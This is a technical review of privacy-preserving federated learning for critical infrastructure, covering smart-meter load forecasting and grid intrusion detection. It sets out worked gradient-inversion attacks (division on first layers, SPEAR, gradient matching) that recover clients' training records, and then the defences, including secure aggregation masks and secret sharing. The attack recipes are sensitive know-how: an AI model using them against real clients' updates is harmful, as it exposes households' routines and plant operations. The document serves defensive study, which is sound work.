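# Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Critical Infrastructure: Threats to Data Confidentiality and Constraints on Deployment

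## How infrastructure operators train a shared model, and what must stay confidential

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by several parties that do not want to share it. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting model update to an aggregation server. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it to the clients for the next round, while the raw data stays with the clients. Operators of critical infrastructure are interested in the method because their data is spread across many owners and sites, and much of it is either personal or useful to an attacker.

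The European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive defines critical infrastructure as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary for an essential service, meaning one that is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. US law is stricter, covering only systems and assets whose loss would have "a debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that this definition dates from 2001 and is still law, that the US government recognises 16 sectors, and that private companies own much of the infrastructure in them. Because of this private ownership, there is often nobody who can order a region's operators to pool their data.

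### Two examples

The first example is household electricity forecasting, the setting of *TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025). A distribution system operator, which runs the local low-voltage grid, wants to predict the load of individual households so that it can manage the grid better at street level. European data-protection law prevents it from collecting everyone's readings centrally to train a model, so each smart meter becomes a client. The meter cuts its record into training samples, each of which pairs a stretch of readings with the readings that followed, and the model learns to predict the later readings from the earlier ones. Both halves of a sample need protecting because both record the household's own consumption.

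The second is intrusion detection across several grid operators. An attacker can spread a campaign over many substations and companies so that events at each site look legitimate, and only someone who correlates them can recognise the attack. Thwe, Presekal and Ştefanov argue in *Federated Deep Packet Inspection for Intrusion Detection in Interconnected Power Grids* that no single operator sees enough to learn such patterns, and that data rules make it impractical to share raw traffic from operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. In their design, each substation or control centre trains a classifier that sorts network packets into normal traffic and types of attack, and sends only the classifier's weights to a cloud server.

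### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced federated learning, with mobile phones in mind, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a typical training round into five steps. The server selects some clients, then sends them the current model weights and a training program. Each client computes an update on its own data. The server aggregates these updates, then uses the result to update the shared model.

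The arithmetic is short. Let $w_t$ be the model's weights at the start of round $t$. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ training samples, and $n$ is the total over all clients in the round. Let $F_k(w)$ be the average error of a model with weights $w$ on client $k$'s samples. The quantity to reduce is the average error over everybody's samples:

$$f(w) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$$

In the simplest scheme, FedSGD, each client sends one gradient, the list of numbers saying how each weight should change to reduce the error on its data. That gradient is $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$, and the server takes one step against the weighted average, with a step size $\eta$ called the learning rate:

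$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Because the weighted average of the clients' gradients equals $\nabla f(w_t)$, the server takes the same step it would take if all the data were in one place. However, every client must send a message for every step. Meijer and colleagues use a variant in which each meter computes its gradient on a single batch of samples and the server weights all meters equally.

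FedAvg saves messages by letting each client take many steps before it reports. The client starts from $w_t$, splits its data into batches of size $B$, and for each batch $b$ repeats

$$w^k \leftarrow w^k - \eta\, \nabla \ell(w^k; b)$$

where $\ell$ is the average error on the batch. After $E$ passes over its data it sends the weights it has reached, $w^k_{t+1}$, and the server averages them:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

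In each round, a client with $n_k$ samples takes $E\,n_k/B$ steps, where $E$ is the number of passes over its data and $B$ is the batch size. With 600 samples, batches of 50 and 20 passes, the client takes 240 steps and sends one message. With a single pass and the whole data set as one batch, FedAvg is the same as FedSGD, which takes one step per round. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with FedAvg than with FedSGD.

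Sending new weights instead of a gradient makes little difference to confidentiality, because the server knows $w_t$ and can subtract the new weights from it. Under FedSGD, the difference $w_t - w^k_{t+1}$ is $\eta g_k$, so the server can recover the gradient. Under FedAvg with plain gradient descent, the difference is $\eta$ times a sum of gradients, each computed at a point along a local training path that is not sent to the server. This sum reveals the client's data less clearly than a single gradient does, but it still contains information about that data.

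FedAvg also no longer matches central training exactly. When clients' data follow different patterns, their local steps change the model in different ways, and the average of the results may suit none of them. Thwe and colleagues simulated the 27 substations of a standard test grid, ten of which trained in any one round. When every substation had the same mix of traffic, the federated detector reached 97.5% accuracy after ten rounds, against 97.61% for a detector with access to all the data. The gap in recall, roughly the share of attacks that a detector catches, was much wider, with 83% for the federated model and 93.72% for the central one. When each substation saw only normal traffic and two types of attack, which is closer to real conditions, the federated model's recall fell to 58.69% and its precision, the share of alarms that are right, fell to 52.07%. Its accuracy was still 95.57%,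 presumably because most packets are harmless, so accuracy is a poor guide to how many attacks the detector misses. The simulation represented a single operator's substations and ran on one workstation, so the results may not carry over to a federation of separate companies.

### A few utilities or thousands of meters

Federated learning is called cross-silo when the clients are organisations and cross-device when they are devices. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, put the usual number of clients at no more than about a hundred for organisations and up to millions for devices. According to Avent and colleagues, organisations are almost always online and can take part in every round, and the server can address each one by name. In cross-device training, 5% or more of the devices are expected to drop out during a round. The server cannot single out a device by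 an identifier and will probably use any given device only once in a training task.

The usual description of cross-device federated learning is based on phones and only partly fits meters and inverters. Both are numerous, and meters have little spare computing power. But a meter stays at one address, which the utility knows. A federation of meters can therefore be as large as a cross-device system while having known participants, as a cross-silo system does. This makes privacy harder to protect, because the server may be able to follow the same household from round to round.

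The two settings also differ in whose information needs protection. Meijer and colleagues point out that a meter's entire data set concerns one private party, so any information the server obtains about the client is about that household. A utility's data set may hold records on thousands of customers and also reveal how the utility runs its plant. A defence that hides any single record does not necessarily hide how the plant is run.

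### From the field device to the server

Engineers describe industrial networks with the Purdue model, a stack of levels that rises from physical equipment to office computers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies, describes the levels as follows. Level 0 holds sensors and actuators, and Level 1 holds the local controllers that regulate a process automatically. Level 2 holds the supervisory systems and operator screens for one process or production line. Level 3 holds the systems for the whole site, such as historians, which are databases of past measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. A demilitarised zone (DMZ) usually separates the plant from the business networks, and all traffic between them has to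 pass through this buffer network.

Imperatrice and Romano (2026), in *Toward Realistic Privacy Risk in FL-Enabled OT Intrusion Detection Systems*, trace the path of a model update. Solar panels, batteries and sensors produce measurements at Level 0. A smart inverter at Level 1 reads them over Modbus, a common industrial protocol, and trains the model locally. Its update then passes up through the supervisory levels to an aggregation server in the DMZ, which combines it with the other updates and sends the new model back down. Firewalls along the way can detect that an update has passed, but not what it reveals about the process. In the smart-grid testbed that Imperatrice and Romano are building to audit leakage, encrypted tunnels protect every message in transit, but the server holds each client's update in readable form just before averaging them.

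Other designs place training and aggregation elsewhere. According to CISA, any Level 1 controllers that use AI run lightweight, pre-trained models. Training on an inverter is therefore ambitious, and an operator might prefer to train at Level 3, next to the historian, so that the update would reflect a whole site instead of one device. *RESILAGENT* (Kekatos, Koutidis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a security architecture for power grids in which raw control-system data stay on the operator's premises and operators share only model updates and signed threat reports. However, Kekatos and colleagues class federated learning as a later extension, outside the four technologies they consider necessary for a first deployment. In *Optimizing Federated Learning for Scalable Power-demand Forecasting in Microgrids* (2025), household smart meters compute the updates, and a cloud service coordinates the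 training and aggregates the updates.

CISA encourages operators to push data out of the OT network so that outside AI systems need no standing access to that network. Federated learning fits this advice reasonably well when clients send model updates out. Bringing the shared model back in is harder to reconcile with it, because every round starts with new weights arriving from outside, even if the client opens the connection and fetches them.

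### What the data give away, and to whom

A household's load curve is the sum of the power its appliances draw, and non-intrusive load monitoring estimates the power or on-off state of each appliance from a window of total readings. *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (Zhang and Mustafa, 2026) describes methods for doing this, from combinatorial search to neural networks. It is then easy to infer when people get up, cook, or are away. The paper uses readings taken every minute. Less frequent readings would make individual appliances harder to distinguish, but a long absence would probably still show.

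Sacramento's municipal utility searched its customers' consumption data for a decade and gave police looking for cannabis growers more than 33,000 tips about "high" usage households, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. EFF, which represents three of the petitioners in the case, reports that a California court has ordered the programme to end because it violated a state privacy statute. The utility searched actual readings, and no federated learning was involved. But the case is relevant to who should count as an adversary, because a utility is the kind of organisation that would run the aggregation server in a load-forecasting federation.

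Among the other secrets industrial operators hold, CISA singles out two kinds of OT data. Engineering configuration data, such as network diagrams, asset inventories and control logic, remain valuable to an attacker for years. Process measurements, such as voltages, pressures, temperatures and flow rates, are short-lived but show what an organisation is doing and how its systems behave. CISA warns that a model trained on these measurements may retain them in statistical form for longer. Imperatrice and Romano list what somebody might infer from model updates, including operating regimes, production cycles, maintenance conditions and process anomalies. They name industrial espionage and the preparation of cyber-physical attacks as the likely uses. A competitor would care about production cycles, but a saboteur would care more about maintenance, because a plant is easier to bring down when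 a backup unit is out of service.

In the intrusion-detection example, the training data include the operator's control traffic and its history of attacks. An update dominated by two types of attack would suggest which types the operator had faced, and perhaps which types its own detector had never encountered.

Privacy attacks on federated learning differ in how much they try to recover. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover the training data themselves, such as one household's load curve for a particular day. Researchers call this gradient inversion when the attacker works from a client's update. In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn only whether a given record was in a client's training data, such as whether an operator's traffic included a known piece of malware. In property inference, the attacker looks for a general fact about the data that need not appear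 in any single record, such as that a plant runs at night. Reconstruction is the obvious threat to a household, but property inference may well be worse for a plant, because an intruder has little use for the exact packets and can do much more with knowledge of the operating regime.

McMahan and colleagues recognized this problem from the start. In a footnote, they described a simple text model that takes word counts as input. The non-zero entries of its gradient show exactly which words the user typed. They also observed that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it. This is correct but gives little reassurance, because the limit still allows an update to reveal all of the data. Avent and colleagues state that federated learning alone provides no formal privacy guarantee.

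### The adversaries

How much an attacker can recover depends on where the attacker sits. The table assumes plain federated learning, without any of the defences.

| Adversary | What it sees | What it can alter | What it can aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest-but-curious server | Every client's update in every round, the shared model, the training settings | Nothing | Reconstruction, membership inference or property inference against a chosen client |
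| Malicious server | The same | The model it sends out, the choice of clients, the protocol | The same, with clients manipulated into revealing more |
| Colluding clients | The shared model in each round they join, and their own updates | Their own updates | Inference about the remaining clients; if only one client is outside the group, its update by subtraction |
| Eavesdropper on the network | Whole messages if they are unencrypted, otherwise only their timing and size | Nothing | With unencrypted messages, the same as the honest-but-curious server; otherwise, who takes part and when |
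| Recipient of the finished model | The final weights, or only the model's answers to queries | Its own queries | Membership and property inference about the training data as a whole |

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but analyses everything it receives. Most attack research assumes such a server. Imperatrice and Romano call it a realistic lower bound, but it is still a capable attacker. In the work of Meijer and colleagues, the server has the model architecture, error function, learning rate and batch size, and a separate data set that resembles the clients' data. An attacker can easily get such data for household load, because researchers have published large collections of household readings. Comparable recordings of a particular utility's control traffic should be harder to get, although public OT data sets exist and Thwe and colleagues trained on several.

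Removing the senders' names from the updates, as McMahan and colleagues suggested, may not be enough to hide who sent them. *IntraShuffler* (2026) treats each household as one client and considers an adversarial server that receives the updates in shuffled order, then uses a model trained on older data to try to link them back to clients.

It is hard to know in advance whether a real server would stay honest. *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), published by the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, contains interviews with winners of a UK-US prize competition on privacy technology. According to its introduction, designers can rarely be confident about which kind of attacker they will face, and a wrong guess may leave the system under-defended. One of the winners, Mat Weldon of the UK's Office for National Statistics, remarks that it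 is easier to design a new federated system than to test one by attacking it. For a group of utilities, the risk depends partly on who owns the server. The owner, whether a member utility, a vendor or a cloud company, gets the view in the first row of the table, and an intruder who breaks into the server gets the view in the second.

In a poisoning attack, a client sends false updates to spoil the model or plant a hidden fault in it. This threatens the model's integrity, which is a separate problem from confidentiality.

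Four defences recur in the literature. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not any individual update. Homomorphic encryption lets the server add up the updates while they remain encrypted. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, meant to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. Differential privacy adds noise to put a mathematical limit on how much one record or client can change what the system releases. Avent and colleagues distinguish between protecting the computation of a result and limiting what the result reveals. Only differential privacy limits what the result reveals, so the other three defences do not address the last row of the table.

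The evidence on leaks and defences varies in kind and strength. A mathematical proof holds for any data that meet its assumptions, but data from a real plant may not meet them. An attack experiment shows what an attack recovered from a particular model and data set. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because a better attack might succeed. Hardware measurements show how much energy, time and bandwidth a defence uses on a particular device. Testbeds and pilots show whether the whole system runs on equipment like the operators' own, usually at a small scale. Regulatory reviews and surveys record what authorities expect and what researchers and operators report, but they do not test whether a defence works.

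## What the mathematics shows a gradient can reveal

A server can sometimes recover a training record exactly from the gradient a client sends. In the simplest case, the client computes the gradient on a single record, and the server recovers that record with one division, using the gradient of a fully connected layer, where every neuron receives every number in the input. Larger batches, other kinds of layer and local training steps make recovery harder, though some protect less than one might expect.

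### Recovering one record by division

Take a load-forecasting model whose first layer is fully connected. Each neuron $j$ in that layer multiplies the readings in the input $x$ by its weights $w_j$, adds up the products and adds a constant $b_j$, the bias:

$$z_j = w_j \cdot x + b_j$$

Let $\ell$ be the model's error on this record, and let $\delta_j$ be the rate at which the error changes as $z_j$ changes. A small increase in the bias raises $z_j$ by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is $\delta_j$. A small increase in the weight on one reading raises $z_j$ by that amount times the reading, so the gradient for that weight is $\delta_j$ times the reading. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, set out the result, which goes back to work from 2017:

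$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = \delta_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = \delta_j\, x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{\partial \ell / \partial w_j}{\partial \ell / \partial b_j}$$

Suppose the record holds four load readings, 0.4, 0.3, 1.8 and 0.6 kW, and the neuron's bias gradient is 0.5. The weight gradient is then (0.2, 0.15, 0.9, 0.3). The client sends both gradients, and dividing each entry of the weight gradient by 0.5 recovers the four readings.

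The server needs no prior knowledge of the household. The rest of the network can be of any kind, because it affects the result only through $\delta_j$, which cancels. But at least one neuron in the layer must have a non-zero bias gradient, and the layer must be the first one, because in a later layer the same division returns the output of the earlier layers. Clients often rescale their readings to lie between 0 and 1. A server that does not know the scale then recovers the shape of the load curve but not the kilowatts, though the shape is enough to show when a household was out.

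### Why a batch protects only partly

Clients normally compute a gradient on a batch of records, and the result is the average of the records' individual gradients. Add a second record to the example, with readings of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.4 kW and a bias gradient of 0.25. Its weight gradient is (0.05, 0.05, 0.075, 0.6). Over both records, the weight gradients add up to (0.25, 0.2, 0.975, 0.9) and the bias gradients to 0.75. Averaging halves both sums, so their ratio stays the same, and dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient now gives (0.333, 0.267, 1.3, 1.2).

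This is an average of the two records, weighted two thirds to the first and one third to the second, in proportion to their bias gradients. It merges a peak of 1.8 kW in the third reading and one of 2.4 kW in the fourth into a plateau that neither record contains. The server still learns that consumption was higher in the second half of the window.

Bouros and Liavas (2026) point out in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* that the weights in such a mixture always add up to one. Some can be negative, however. If the second record's bias gradient were −0.25, the division would return (0.6, 0.4, 3.3, −1.2). A household without solar panels cannot have a negative load, so the −1.2 would at least reveal to the server that the result was a mixture.

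The protection also varies from neuron to neuron. Many networks pass $z_j$ through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. A record that makes $z_j$ negative has no effect on the neuron's output, so its $\delta_j$ is zero and it adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one record in the batch activates a neuron, the division returns that record exactly, however large the batch is. A dishonest server can alter the model to cause this.

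### Forecasting targets and class labels

The last layer of a forecasting model is usually fully connected too, and it can give away the readings that the model was learning to predict. Let $h$ be the input to that layer, $W$ and $b$ its weights and biases, $N$ the number of readings it predicts and $y$ their true values. With mean squared error, the bias gradient is $\frac{2}{N}(Wh + b - y)$. For a batch of one record, Meijer and colleagues solve this for the target:

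$$y = Wh + b - \frac{N}{2}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b}$$

The server knows $W$ and $b$ and finds $h$ by division as before, so it can compute the model's forecast. If a model that predicts a single reading forecasts 0.9 kW and its bias gradient is −0.6, the true reading was 0.9 + 0.6/2 = 1.2 kW. Meijer and colleagues state that the bias gradient must be invertible, but it is a list of numbers, not a square matrix, and the division needs only one non-zero entry. With several records in the batch, the bias gradient contains only their average forecasting error, and this formula cannot recover the error for each record.

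An intrusion detector has class labels instead of targets, and labels leak even more readily. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, showed that a server can always extract the label from a single record's gradient if the model is differentiable and trained with cross-entropy, the usual error function for classifiers. In the last layer, the bias gradient for each class is the probability that the model gave to that class, minus one if the class is correct. Only the true class therefore has a negative entry. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, report that earlier methods recovered only overall label statistics for larger batches.

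### Separating the records in a larger batch

In the two-record example, each neuron gives the server a different mixture of the records, because the values of $\delta$ differ between neurons. The mixtures from two neurons both lie on the straight line through the two records, so the server can find the line but not where the records are on it. The zeros that ReLU produces can reveal those positions.

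Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues (2024), in *SPEAR*, used this to build what they describe as the first attack to recover whole batches of more than one record exactly without altering the model. Let $B$ be the number of records, $d$ the number of readings in each and $m$ the number of neurons. Put the records side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$, and put the values of $\delta$ in a matrix $\Delta$ with one row per neuron and one column per record. The layer's weight gradient is then

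$$G = \Delta X^{\top}$$

The rank of $G$, meaning the number of its rows that are independent of one another, is at most $B$. Normally it equals $B$, so the server can read off the batch size. A standard factorisation splits $G$ into $L$ and $R$, with $G = LR$, but there are infinitely many ways to do this. The right one differs from the server's by a $B \times B$ matrix $Q$:

$$\Delta = LQ, \qquad X^{\top} = Q^{-1}R$$

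If $\Delta$ and $X$ have full rank and $B$ is no larger than either $d$ or $m$, exactly one such $Q$ exists, and finding it is equivalent to finding the records.

To find $Q$, the server picks $B-1$ rows of $L$ at random. If the same record left all of the corresponding neurons inactive and the rows are linearly independent, only one direction $q$ is perpendicular to every row, and it is that record's column of $Q$ up to scale. The server checks each candidate by computing $Lq$. In an untrained network, a correct candidate gives zeros for about half of the neurons, while a wrong one gives far fewer. Once the server has $B$ good candidates, it uses the bias gradients to set their scales. Finally, it compares the neurons that the recovered records would activate with the pattern of zeros.

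The chance that a random pick works nearly halves with each additional record. A graphics processor can easily make the roughly 180,000 picks that a batch of 16 takes on average, but the search becomes impractical beyond about 25 records. With 200 neurons in the layer, Dimitrov and colleagues recovered 99% of batches of 20 images but only 63% of batches of 24.

*SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the random picks with an optimisation that searches for directions that make $Lq$ sparse (mostly zeros). This removes the exponential growth in computing time. The table gives the share of image batches that its main version recovered.

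| Neurons in the layer | Batches recovered, by batch size |
|---|---|
| 200 | 95% at 20 records, 77% at 25, 25% at 30 |
| 1,000 | 100% at 65 records, 41% at 100, none at 150 |
| 4,000 | 100% at 100 and at 150 records, 7% at 210 |

A different optimiser raised the share for 210 records to 77%, so the last figure is not an upper limit. Narrow layers still clearly resist the attack better, which favours the small models that a smart meter can run.

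The requirement that a batch have no more records than each record has readings is more restrictive. In a larger batch, the records cannot be linearly independent, so the factorisation can no longer separate them. Diana and colleagues remark that tabular data rarely meet this condition. Records of a dozen sensor values from a control system would fail it with any ordinary batch size. Load curves can meet it, since Meijer and colleagues use input windows of 96 quarter-hourly or 48 half-hourly readings, and a batch of 32 such windows is within either limit.

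Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recover batches without relying on rank. Their attack starts with any record that is the only one to activate some neuron. Once the server has that record and its label, it can compute what the record contributed to every other neuron and subtract that contribution. In the worked example, subtracting the second record's contribution from the mixed gradient leaves (0.2, 0.15, 0.9, 0.3) and 0.5, and dividing the vector by 0.5 returns the first record. Each subtraction may leave another record as the only one remaining at some neuron, and the attack repeats until there are no more such neurons.

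Without subtraction, a neuron can isolate only records at the outer edge of the batch, because its threshold makes a single flat cut through the data. When records contain few readings, those at the edge tend to be the unusual ones. By subtracting the outer records, the attack exposes the inner ones. It recovered 94 to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from a model that the server had not altered, and all the records in a tabular batch of 64. The published method is for classifiers with a fully connected first layer and ReLU, and it needs the gradient of a single batch. It therefore suits intrusion detection better than load forecasting.

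### Matching a guessed gradient to the observed one

When a model does not begin with a fully connected layer, or the batch is too large for exact methods, the server has to search. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced the approach that most later attacks build on. The server makes a random guess at the input and the target, and computes the gradient that the guess would have produced. It then adjusts the guess step by step to bring this gradient closer to the observed gradient $g$:

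$$(\hat{x}, \hat{y}) = \arg\min_{x,\,y} \left\| \nabla_w\, \ell(x, y; w) - g \right\|^2$$

Each adjustment requires the derivative of a gradient, so the model has to be twice differentiable, which is why Zhu and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth function. Later attacks use other measures of distance and often add a term that penalises implausible guesses. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse a general version of this kind in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*. Some attacks compare only the directions of the two gradients and ignore their lengths. This works poorly for forecasting because the length depends on the forecasting error and therefore on the target. Meijer and colleagues found that such attacks recovered noisier targets.

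The true batch always reproduces the observed gradient, but other batches may too. A batch of $B$ records with $d$ inputs and one target each has $B(d+1)$ unknowns, while the gradient supplies one equation for each of the model's $M$ parameters. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (2022) therefore gives $B(d+1) \le M$ as a minimum requirement for identifying every record. By the same count, if a model predicts 96 readings from the previous 96, each record has 192 unknowns, so the gradient of a model with 10,000 parameters could identify every record only in a batch of 52 or fewer.

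Meeting this requirement does not guarantee a unique answer, because some equations may be redundant. In the worked example, a single record of (0.333, 0.267, 1.3, 1.2) could produce the same gradient at that neuron as the two real records together, and only the gradients at other neurons can rule it out. A record that the model already predicts perfectly under mean squared error adds nothing to the gradient, so no method can recover it from that gradient. *R-GAP* (2020) notes that it is hard to tell without a test whether matching will converge to a unique solution, and proposes counting the constraints layer by layer to predict this.

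Even when the answer is unique, the search may not find it. Bouros and Liavas describe the objective as highly non-convex, meaning that it has many valleys, and the one where the search ends depends on the starting guess. Zhu and colleagues found that their basic search converged too slowly on batches. They blamed the many orderings of the records, all of which fit equally well, and got better results by adjusting one record at a time.

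Guo and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the image resolution. However, the proof assumes a strongly convex objective, which has a single minimum. That assumption fails when two different records can be swapped without changing the gradient, so the bound is better read as a tendency than as a guarantee. Their other theoretical point, that an attacker who matches gradients has trouble telling apart records with similar gradients, seems more robust. A household whose weekdays look alike would presumably benefit from this, although an attacker who recovered a typical weekday would already know a good deal.

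Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, distinguish two ways that gradient inversion fails on image models. In some models, nothing in the attack's objective favours the true image over random changes to the guess. In others, the objective provides a signal near the true image, but it is too weak to determine the image fully.

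The algebra of fully connected layers can make the search easier. Bouros and Liavas restrict the guess to the line, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, on which the mixtures lie. For two records of four readings each, the search then has two unknowns, the records' positions on the line, instead of eight.

A server's operator may find a good match and still not know whether it is the right record. Diana and colleagues point out that a person can often see that a reconstructed image is wrong, but a wrong row of numbers may look plausible.

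### Local steps, recurrent gates and normalisation layers

If a client has a single record, the server can still recover the input $x$ after several local FedAvg steps by dividing the total weight update by the total bias update. Each step contributes some $\delta$ to the bias and $\delta x$ to the weights. If the bias gradients over three steps are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the server divides $1.2x$ by 1.2. This holds for plain gradient descent but not for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately and so break the proportion between the two updates.

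For several records, Dimitrov and colleagues show that the total first-layer update is still a sum of $\Delta$ matrices times the same $X^{\top}$. The zeros mostly stay in the same places because the weights change little between steps. Dimitrov and colleagues recovered 90% of 20-image data sets after 50 local passes. Under a looser standard of success, *SPEAR++* recovered 92% of 150-image data sets after 15 passes in batches of 30.

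The batch size in the rank condition is now the number of records the client used in the whole round. A meter that trains on a year of daily windows has 365 records of 96 readings each, which is far too many for the SPEAR methods. Local training therefore protects against these methods mainly through the number of records and much less through the number of steps. The steps themselves do more to hinder matching attacks, and Guo and colleagues conclude that realistic FedAvg resists those attacks.

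Many forecasting models use a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which reads the window one value at a time and updates an internal state. It applies the same weights to every reading, so each weight's gradient adds up contributions from the whole window. If the $\delta$ values for the four readings in the first record were 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, then even with one record in the batch, the division would return 0.7 kW, a weighted average over time. Meijer and colleagues argue that these models are also hard to invert because the gates discard information and different sequences can lead to the same state. That makes a search harder, but it does not prove that different sequences produce the same gradient.

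Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's values using their mean and variance over the current batch. If it directly follows the first layer, subtracting the mean cancels that layer's bias, so the bias gradient is zero and the division fails. The rescaling also makes each record's gradient depend on the other records, which removes the zeros that SPEAR needs. Valadi and colleagues found that one image model resisted matching when clients normalised with the current batch's statistics, but not when they used fixed ones.

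However, clients often send running averages of these statistics with the update, and these averages also leak information. By default, the new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the batch mean. If the server sent out 0.80 and receives 0.83 after one step, the batch mean was 10 × 0.83 − 9 × 0.80 = 1.1. When the layer normalises the readings themselves, this mean is the client's average load over the batch.

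### From a proven leak to a real system

The proofs don't establish how often operators' systems meet their conditions. That depends on the models operators choose, the batches their clients use, and whether the server sees individual updates. According to Meijer and colleagues, developers of federated forecasting for smart meters consider fully connected networks because these can train on cheap hardware. The division works on these networks, but cheap hardware also means narrow layers, from which the SPEAR methods recover only small batches.

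Some of the theory also depends on assumptions about typical networks. To estimate how many picks they need, Dimitrov and colleagues treat the zeros in $\Delta$ as independent coin flips. The estimate was accurate for a layer of 2,000 neurons, but a layer of 200 needed about 20 times as many picks as the wider one. Their tests used images and a standard table of census records. Successive windows from one household's load curve overlap and repeat from day to day, so they may nearly violate the full-rank condition, which would make small rounding errors matter much more.

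Dimitrov and colleagues show that, in the settings SPEAR covers, the gradient very probably determines the whole batch even when it contains well over 25 records, and that only computing time prevented recovery. About a year and a half later, *SPEAR++* eliminated much of that computing time. A server can store updates indefinitely, so an operator whose data stay sensitive for years has to consider future attacks on the updates it sends today.

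## What the proofs behind each defence guarantee

The four defences differ in what they hide, from whom, and under what assumptions. The table shows what each one guarantees when its assumptions hold.

| Defence | What it hides, and from whom | Main assumptions | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Each client's update, from the server and the other clients | At least two clients stay outside any colluding group; enough clients finish the round | The sum and the finished model |
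| Homomorphic encryption | Each client's update, from the server; also the sum, if only clients decrypt it | The server cannot get the decryption key | The sum, to whoever decrypts it, and the finished model |
| Trusted execution environment | Each client's update, from the owner of the server | The processor resists attack and its signing keys stay secret | Whatever the protected program releases |
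| Differential privacy | One unit of data, from anyone who sees the noisy result | Somebody trustworthy adds the noise and counts every release | Patterns that many units share |

### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation is older than federated learning. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) traces it to wireless sensor networks and, later, smart meters. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) adapted it to model updates from phones, and most later protocols start from that design.

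Suppose utilities A, B and C hold the numbers 5, 7 and 3, each standing for one entry of a model update. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. A and B use 10, A and C use 4, and B and C use 6. One member of each pair adds the mask to its number, and the other subtracts it from its own.

- A sends 5 + 10 + 4 = 19.
- B sends 7 − 10 + 6 = 3.
- C sends 3 − 4 − 6 = −7.

The server adds the three messages and gets 15, the sum of 5, 7 and 3, because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

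With ordinary numbers, an unusually large message would still hint at a large update. Real protocols therefore round the updates to integers and let all arithmetic wrap around at some limit. If the limit is 100, C sends 93 instead of −7, and the total of 115 wraps to 15. When the masks are uniformly random, every message from 0 to 99 is equally likely whatever the client holds. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, state the guarantee as

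$$I\Big(\{y_i\};\ \{x_i\}\ \Big|\ \sum_i x_i,\ z_T\Big) = 0$$

where $x_i$ are the updates, $y_i$ the masked messages and $z_T$ everything that a colluding group $T$ knows. $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Somebody who already has the sum and the colluders' knowledge learns nothing more from the messages.

If C loses its connection before it sends anything, the server has only 19 and 3, which add up to 22 instead of the 12 that A and B hold together. The surplus is the masks 4 and 6, which C's message would have cancelled. Bonawitz and colleagues fix this with secret sharing, which splits a secret into shares so that any $t$ of them reconstruct it and fewer reveal nothing. To share the mask 6 with $t = 2$, C can pick a random straight line that passes through 6 at zero, such as $6 + 5x$, and hand out its heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are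 11, 16 and 21. Any two heights determine the line and hence the 6, while one height fits every possible secret. The utilities do this for all masks before they send their messages. When C drops out, A and B give the server their shares of the 4 and the 6, which the server reconstructs and subtracts from 22 to get 12.

This repair can expose C's value if C was only slow. If its −7 arrives after the server has reconstructed the masks, the server can add 4 and 6 back and read the 3. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore give each client a second, private mask. If C's private mask is 20, C sends 13 instead of −7 and hands out shares of the 20 as well. The server may ask for shares of a client's pairwise masks or of its private mask, and honest clients never release both for the same client. When the late 13 arrives, the server can turn it into 23, which is C's 3 plus an unknown 20.

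A dishonest server could tell some clients that C had dropped out and others that it had not, to collect both kinds of share. A higher threshold $t$ prevents this. Bonawitz and colleagues set $t$ at more than half of the clients when the server follows the protocol, two thirds when it may misreport dropouts, and four fifths when it can also read some clients' memory. With four fifths, a federation of five utilities can lose at most one member in a round.

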